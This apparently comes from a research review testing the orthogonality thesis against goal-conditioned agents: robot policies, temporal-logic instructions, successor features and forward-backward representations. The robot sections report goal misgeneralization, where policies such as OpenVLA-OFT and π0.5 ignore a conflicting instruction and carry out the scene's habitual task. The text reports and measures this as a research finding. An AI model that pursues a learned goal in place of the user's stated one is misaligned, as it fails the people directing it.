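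In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from several models and measured how often they still completed the task. The table shows success rates in percent for two of them, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

| Model and input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, image only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
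| π0.5, with instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5, image only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

With the instruction, both models appear to follow instructions well in every group. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT does as well as before on the Object tasks, but on the Goal tasks both models succeed only as often as they would by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), removing language lowered another policy's success rate from 95.8% to 9.2% on the Goal group and by at most 11.2 points on the others. The pattern extends beyond LIBERO. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that had them.

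Removing the instruction shows that a model can do without it, but not what the model does when the instruction conflicts with the scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, kept the scene fixed and gave the robot the instruction for a different task. On the Goal tasks, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 97% of the time. On the Object tasks, it did so at most 1% of the time and carried out the scene's usual task 97% to 100% of the time. A single network trained on all four task groups behaved the same way, so one policy can follow its goal input in one scene and ignore it in another. In similar tests in *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT never lifted the newly named object and lifted the usual one in 94% of episodes.

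These robots are competently doing something other than what the user asked, which fits Langosco and colleagues' definition. An experiment by Fang and colleagues bears on the condition Shah and colleagues added. They instructed three models to move background objects, then repeated the test with the usual target object removed from the scene. Average success rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore do some of the tasks they had failed, and the presence of the usual object had caused those failures. Still, 60% of attempts failed after it was removed, so lack of skill accounts for many of the failures too.

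Fang and colleagues also amplified the instruction's influence without retraining the model. They computed the robot's action with the instruction and without it, then moved the action further in the direction of the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Any ω above 1 strengthens the instruction's influence. For π0.5, this raised average success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, and to 21.7% when a separately trained model supplied the action predicted without the instruction. The goal input affected the network somewhat, but too little to outweigh the scene.

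Some published scores in this area are unreliable. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that the released code for the *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) benchmark gave models the original instruction in some tests that were meant to change it. With the error corrected, π0.5 still succeeded on only 11% of tests with a changed target. A scripted program given exact object positions succeeded on 90%, so the tasks were feasible.

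When a network can predict the goal from the scene, it may ignore the goal it is given, but it doesn't always do so. When instructions conflicted with the scene's usual task on the Object tasks, π0.5 did the instructed task 28% of the time, the usual task 30% of the time, and neither 42% of the time. Xie and Alanwar also tried to create the shortcut deliberately. They retrained a model on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task, so that every training image identified the task. The model still followed conflicting instructions 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without the squares. They think the model had already learned to use instructions before this training, so it could fit the data with them before it learned what the squares meant. What a network already knows therefore helps determine which of the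 shortcuts in its training data it takes.

### Agents whose goals are states

The robots in these tests learned mostly by imitating demonstrations, and their goals were given as sentences. There is much less evidence on reinforcement learning agents with an explicit goal input. Dorn, Alex and Krueger's workshop paper *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* studied a simple environment in which the input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why they pursued the ones they did. The paper suggests that subtle features of the environment act as a hidden goal input.

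There is good indirect evidence that standard goal-reaching agents use their goal input for goals within the training range. Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot arm pushed a box to a changing target almost every time. Only the goal input revealed the target, so the arm could not have done this if it had ignored that input.

When the state shows what to do next, a policy can succeed without being given its goal. Saxena and colleagues trained a simulated robot to hang a tool on a frame, with a series of subgoals for the stages of the task. The robot's final success rate rose when they removed the subgoal from the policy's input and kept it only in the critic, which is used in training. The policy evidently didn't need to be told its current subgoal. They tried this on one task, and they suspect that the subgoal input had caused confusion during transitions between stages.

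No one seems to have directly tested whether state-reaching agents trained with hindsight relabeling or contrastive learning pursue the goal they are given. Such a test would pair each starting region of a maze with its own goal region during training, swap the pairs afterwards, and record where the agent ends up when it misses. The last step matters most, because success rates can't distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is lost. In Yang and colleagues' point-robot experiment, for instance, one agent stayed in the upper half of the plane when its goal was in the lower half. It may have gone straight to a practised goal, which would be goal misgeneralization, or it may have drifted because it was lost. Its success rate would be zero in both cases.

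## Whether state-reaching goals are a rich enough class

The orthogonality thesis covers more or less any final goal, but most of the agents in these experiments accept only state-reaching goals. An agent could reach every state perfectly and still give us little evidence about goals that involve weighing one outcome against another, such as choosing between a safe option and a gamble.

### A choice that no reaching goal reproduces

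Suppose an agent values three possible outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. It can take the middle outcome for certain, or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The gamble is worth p on average, so the agent should accept it only when p is above 0.5.

A reaching goal divides the outcomes into successes and failures, and the agent maximizes its chance of success. If all outcomes arrive equally late, so that discounting makes no difference, these are the possibilities:

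| Outcomes that count as success | Chance with the safe option | Chance with the gamble | Choice for p between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | p | Always gamble |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | Never gamble |
| Worst | 0 | 1 − p | Always gamble |
| Best or middle | 1 | p | Never gamble |
| Best or worst | 0 | 1 | Always gamble |
| Middle or worst | 1 | 1 − p | Never gamble |

If all the outcomes count as success, or none do, the agent has no reason to prefer either option. No state-reaching goal makes it switch at p = 0.5, because such a goal can't assign one outcome half the value of another. A user could get the right behaviour by asking for the best outcome when p is high and the middle one when p is low, but then the user is making the trade-off.

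The problem also arises without gambles. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a textbook grid that contains a goal square and a fire. The instruction to reach the goal as quickly as possible picks out the best behaviour but doesn't rank the others, so it gives an agent that can't do the best thing no reason to prefer standing still to walking into the fire.

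### Sets of states

Colas and colleagues start from psychology, where a goal is something that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. In reinforcement learning, they treat a goal as a set of constraints on one or more consecutive states. Most goal-conditioned agents can only be told what to approach, not what to avoid.

The lists of ones and zeros that Vélez García and colleagues gave their agents allow a slightly richer class of goals, since each list specifies a set of states that match on the marked numbers. But one list can only join conditions with "and", so it can't specify "the cube in the left corner or the right corner" or a preference for the left.

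### Instructions in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events should unfold over time. Its basic units are propositions that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the blue region". It combines them using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and the temporal operators F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until".

| Formula | Instruction |
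|---|---|
| F blue | Reach the blue region |
| F (blue ∧ F green) | Reach blue, then green |
| ¬blue U yellow | Reach yellow without entering blue first |
| F G green | Reach green and eventually stay there for good |
| G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬yellow | Keep returning to blue and to green, and never enter yellow |

The first row is an ordinary reaching goal. The second depends on the past, because a robot standing between the regions can't tell from its position whether it has already been to blue. The usual solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, a diagram of the task's stages, and add the current stage to the state. The sequential goals in Richens and colleagues' world-model theorem also involve tracking progress through stages.

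LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021) gives the policy the formula itself. A program rewrites the formula as the agent makes progress, so F (blue ∧ F green) becomes F green once the agent has reached blue. A graph neural network encodes the remaining formula. The method only handles tasks that can be finished.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead turns each way of satisfying a formula into a list of things to reach and avoid. For "reach yellow without entering blue, then reach green", the list has two entries: reach yellow while avoiding blue, then reach green. During training, the agent receives no formulas, only a randomly generated list in each episode. It earns 1 for completing the list and −1 for entering something it should avoid. The lists get longer as the agent improves.

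When a user supplies a formula, a program builds the automaton and finds the lists that would satisfy the formula. The agent then uses its value function to choose the most promising list. For example, if the user wants the agent to reach either green or yellow without ever touching blue, and blue lies in front of green, the agent should head for yellow. On 16 complex tasks in three simulated environments, DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 86% to 100%, and LTL2Action's ranged from 7% to 100%.

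*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on formulas like those in training and on new, more complex ones. In one environment an agent moves between letters on a grid, in another a robot moves between coloured regions, and in the third a robot arm moves its gripper to coloured regions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Letters, familiar | Letters, new | Regions, familiar | Regions, new | Arm, familiar | Arm, new |
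|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 | 1 | 58 | 4 | 37 | 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 | 66 | 85 | 63 | 90 | 82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 | 79 | 92 | 69 | 96 | 75 |
| DeepLTL | 83 | 70 | 84 | 71 | 98 | 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 | 94 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 |

GenZ-LTL generalizes best, probably because its policy receives only the current subgoal of the formula, meaning what to reach now and what to avoid on the way. A complicated new formula therefore becomes a series of familiar inputs. The masks that helped a robot arm grasp new objects worked in the same way.

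Jackermeier and Abate criticized methods that complete one subtask at a time, because they may choose the nearest blue region even when another is closer to the green region they must reach next. GenZ-LTL nevertheless took fewer steps than DeepLTL on the new region tasks, an average of 499 versus 565, although each average covers only successful attempts.

On endless tasks, such as returning to two regions forever while avoiding a third, GenZ-LTL broke the avoidance rule in at most 5% of episodes, compared with 3% to 37% for DeepLTL. Guo and colleagues attribute GenZ-LTL's low violation rate to its explicit treatment of safety constraints. GenZ-LTL's success rate still fell as they added more regions to avoid. A newer method in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a sequence of logical conditions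 and a mechanism for attending to later subgoals.

Temporal logic adds order, memory and prohibitions, but it doesn't solve the problem of the gamble. An episode either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so an agent that maximizes its chance of satisfying one still divides outcomes into successes and failures.

These systems also need a labelling function, a program that determines which propositions are true in each state. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, notes that this function may be unknown when the agent works from images, and suggests learning it or using a pretrained model to detect events. Guo and colleagues list handling propositions not seen in training as an open problem. An agent can follow a new instruction built from propositions it was trained on, but nobody has shown that it can learn a new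 proposition from its description.

### Rewards built from known features

A reward function can give partial credit, so it can represent the gamble. To let users change the reward without retraining the agent, Barreto and colleagues proposed in 2017 that designers write it as a weighted sum of features. Borsa and colleagues describe the features as events that might be desirable or undesirable, such as picking up an object or knocking into something. If φ is the list of features for one step and w is a list of weights, the reward is

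r = φ · w

The successor features ψ of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ] = ψ(s, a) · w

Once an agent has learned ψ for a policy, it can, with a single multiplication, evaluate that policy under any weights.

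In the gamble example, let the two features be "got the best outcome" and "got the middle outcome". The successor features are then (p, 0) for the gamble and (0, 1) for the safe option. With weights (1, 0.5), the gamble is worth p and the safe option 0.5, so the agent correctly switches to the gamble when p rises above 0.5. Weights of (1, 0) and (1, 1) reproduce the reaching goals "best" and "best or middle", and a negative weight represents an outcome to avoid.

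Values for separate reaching goals can't replace successor features, because each describes a different policy. Suppose a door leads to a fork where the agent can collect either prize A or prize B, each worth 1, while another exit leads to a prize worth 1.5. Ignoring discounting, the optimal values for reaching A and for reaching B through the door are both 1. Their sum is 2, but no policy can collect both prizes. The agent should therefore take the other exit.

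An agent also needs a way to choose among its learned policies. Suppose a delivery robot has learned a fast policy and a careful one, and its features are parcels delivered and collisions.

| Policy | Parcels | Collisions | Value if a collision costs 0.1 | Value if a collision costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Careful | 3 | 0.5 | 2.95 | 2.5 |

The robot can change from fast to careful as soon as a user raises the penalty for collisions. Under generalized policy improvement, it repeats this comparison in every state and takes the action with the highest value under any of its policies. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best of the old ones in every state. It can be better, for instance if the robot hurries down empty corridors and slows down near people.

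The guarantee depends on the policies the robot already has. If a user rewarded collisions, as a crash tester might, the rule would guarantee only the three collisions of the fast policy, although a robot trained to collide might manage twenty. Borsa and colleagues state a bound that has this character. With exact successor features, the agent's shortfall from optimal is at most

2/(1 − γ) · ‖φ‖ · ‖w′ − z‖

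where ‖φ‖ is the largest size of the features, w′ is the new list of weights and z is the nearest list for which the agent has a policy. At γ = 0.9, with features no larger than 1 and weights 0.1 apart, the shortfall can be as large as 2. The guarantee weakens steadily as the new goal moves away from the practised ones, although actual performance may not.

Borsa and colleagues pointed out that the goal input of a universal value function approximator determines both the policy the agent follows and the reward used to judge it. Their network takes separate inputs for the policy and the reward, so it can estimate how well the policy for one goal would perform on another.

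### Any reward at all

Successor features still can't represent a reward for something the designer left out of the feature list. One feature for each state-action pair would remove this limit, because any reward that depends only on the state and action is a weighted sum of those features. The successor features then become the successor measure, which gives the discounted probability of each future state-action pair. A policy's value for any such reward is the average reward under this measure, up to a constant factor.

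The measure is far too large to store for most environments, so Touati and Ollivier proposed a compressed version in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). Their forward-backward representation uses two networks:

M(s′ | s, a, z) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

M is the successor measure, here written for states only, and ρ(s′) is how common state s′ is in the training data. The forward network F summarizes where the agent will go, and the backward network B summarizes how the agent can reach s′. The vector z specifies the task, and the policy picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

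To give the agent a new reward r, a user takes a sample of recorded states, multiplies each one's backward embedding by its reward, and averages the results:

z = E[ B(s) r(s) ]

The agent then acts on z without further training. To specify a single goal state g, the user sets z = B(g). Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact representation yields an optimal policy for every reward.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. That is ten for the five-cell corridor, 40,000 for a 100 by 100 grid with four actions, and infinitely many for a robot arm. With fewer numbers, the error in the optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

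For example, suppose the network gives the same backward embedding to "red box delivered" and "blue box delivered", and the two states are equally common. If a user sets a reward of +c for red and −c for blue, the contributions cancel and z is 0. The agent then behaves as if there were no reward, and its error grows in proportion to c.

Learning the representation is also difficult because F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F. In an environment with three states and three actions, Zheng and colleagues found that training had not reached the exact solution after 100,000 updates. Their simpler method learns the successor measure only for the policy that produced the data. The agent then chooses the actions that would do best if it followed that policy afterwards, which amounts to one round of policy improvement. This method converged almost perfectly in the small environment,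 though to a less ambitious target.

The table compares the methods on larger tasks, where none of them trained on the test rewards. The first three rows show average scores for simulated bodies given movement rewards, and the last three show the percentage of goals reached. The last column shows the best score among five other methods for each row.

| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best other method |
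|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant, large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |

An agent that can in principle pursue any reward may do poorly at the simplest one, reaching a state. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this is because the z for a reaching goal depends on a single backward embedding. The ant's 34% in the large maze also looks low beside the 73% that SAW, which accepts only reaching goals, achieved in a bigger OGBench maze. The two studies trained their agents differently, so the comparison is rough, but accepting a wider class of goals does seem to make an agent worse at reaching states.

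### One network for a humanoid robot

Robotics researchers call agents of this kind behavioral foundation models. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one in simulation and ran it on a physical humanoid robot with 29 joints. The training pulled the policy towards human movements from 40 recordings, each several minutes long. Users could then ask the same network to copy a movement, take up a pose or maximize a reward.

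The rewards covered how fast the robot moved and turned, and the height of its wrists and pelvis. They could also be added together, for example to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. This is evidence that one set of learned skills can serve graded goals as well as reaching goals, but the demonstrations on the physical robot were qualitative and covered only a few kinds of reward.

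In simulation, the version built for the real robot did worse than an idealized version that knew the full state and trained under fixed physical conditions. The gap was 2% for copying movements, 11% for poses and 26% for rewards. Li and colleagues attribute the 26% drop partly to rewards that leave little room for error. Results also depended on which recorded states they used to compute z. For one reward, a few samples produced very poor behaviour.

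The method builds on FB-CPR, an earlier algorithm for simulated humanoids. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that FB-CPR struggles with tasks far from the recorded human movements it learns from, such as moving along the ground. In tests from *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), a plain forward-backward agent, which does not use those recordings, did no better overall. It scored between 1 and 43 on eight crawling tasks, while FB-CPR scored between 15 and 192. The methods also differ in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the recordings explain.

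Li and colleagues also found that the range and quality of the robot's behaviour depend on the movements used in training. A reward input lets a user specify a much wider range of goals, but the agent's competence at them still depends on what it practised.

### Objectives that no reward captures

Even the full set of Markov rewards doesn't cover everything a person might want. These rewards depend only on the current state, action and next state, not on earlier events, and Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any of them.

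In one example, an agent has two states and two actions, and it should use each action in exactly one state. Either arrangement is acceptable. Any reward that makes both arrangements optimal also makes both actions optimal in each state. An agent that uses the same action in both states is then optimal too, although the task forbids this. For the same reason, a reward can't capture the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only a position.

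These cases aren't rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in environments that mostly had four states and three actions, and almost every setting produced some sets that no reward could pick out. The share of sets that a reward could pick out fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that there is none. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

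Adding memory to the state solves some of these problems. If the state included the direction of the agent's first move, a penalty for every later change of direction would express the second task. The automata used with temporal logic add memory in the same way. Memory doesn't obviously help with every kind of objective studied in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), which examines multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

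Some goals concern the overall pattern of an agent's behaviour, such as a patrol robot dividing its time evenly between two rooms. If one room has a higher reward, the robot should stay there, and if the rewards are equal, it has no reason to split its time evenly. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) addresses such goals by learning policies that act partly at random, then searching among them for the one that best meets the goal. In theory the method can recover every such policy, but this requires infinitely many numbers in z, and a practical version finds a narrower set.

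Conversely, almost any behaviour can be described as maximizing a reward. Borsa and colleagues note that, for any deterministic policy, a designer can write a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes and a negative reward for every other action. But such a reward only lists the approved actions, and it would be odd to call following that list an agent's final goal.

### Goals that remain untested

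No experiment on goal-conditioned agents comes close to testing a goal like maximizing the number of paperclips. A reaching goal is complete when the agent arrives or, at most, when it has stayed there until the end of the episode. Endless tasks specified in temporal logic are more demanding, but they consist of repeated visits to the same few regions.

A reward of 1 for every paperclip is easy to write, but discounting limits how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.98, a paperclip 1,000 steps away is worth about two billionths of a paperclip now, so the agent gains almost nothing by spending those steps building a factory. A discount factor closer to 1 would help, but it would also make the values harder to learn.

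Forward-backward agents also can't distinguish between rewards that agree on every recorded state. Suppose one user wants as many paperclips as possible, and another wants as many as possible up to 100, after which extra paperclips are bad. If no recorded state contains more than 100 paperclips, both rewards produce the same z, and the agent behaves identically for both users. An unlimited reward function is therefore not enough reason to say that the agent has an unlimited goal.

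State-reaching goals also can't express concepts that are missing from the state. FB-CPR's humanoid senses only its own body, so it can't be given tasks that involve finding its way around or handling objects. A user can't ask any of these agents to make a patient comfortable or a contract fair unless somebody supplies a test for comfort or fairness. Instructions in ordinary language can describe such goals, but an agent may not pursue the goal it is given, as the robots that ignored their instructions show.

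### Whether a narrow input means a narrow skill

Here too, one can reply that the thesis concerns only which agents can exist. Arbital supports this reply with an argument from the size of the space of possible minds. If a mind can be described in a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so the claim that some mind has a given goal has that many chances to be true. Arbital admits that this argument would apply to any property. The argument doesn't depend on trained agents, so the narrowness of their goals isn't evidence against it.

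The thesis also covers fewer goals than "any goal" suggests. Arbital includes maximizing paperclips but excludes goals that nobody could work out how to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. It also excludes goals that specify how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some reason other than valuing them.

The form of the input limits what a user can ask for, but a trained agent may have knowledge that would serve other goals. In contrastive reinforcement learning, for example, the critic learns the same probability ratio that Zheng and colleagues' one-step method estimates. Weighting any reward by this ratio and averaging gives the value of an action under the agent's usual behaviour. An engineer could therefore use a critic trained only to compare reachable states to pursue graded rewards, without collecting new experience. The one-step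 method's score of 645 on the quadruped suggests that this can work well, although one round of improvement won't find behaviour that is very different from what the agent usually does.

Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a humanoid balancing on one leg with a 4 kg payload attached to its torso. With the z computed in the normal way, the robot became unstable and hit something within five seconds. They then searched for a better z by trial and error in simulation, without changing the network's weights, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. The network could already balance with the payload, but the standard way of specifying the goal didn't produce that behavior.

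This supports the reply for goals that recombine what the agent has already experienced. A balancing pose with an extra weight places a new demand on familiar movements, and the gamble ranks familiar outcomes in a new way. The case is much weaker for unlimited quantities and for concepts the agent has never represented, because a better z would need to draw on knowledge that the network has not been shown to have.
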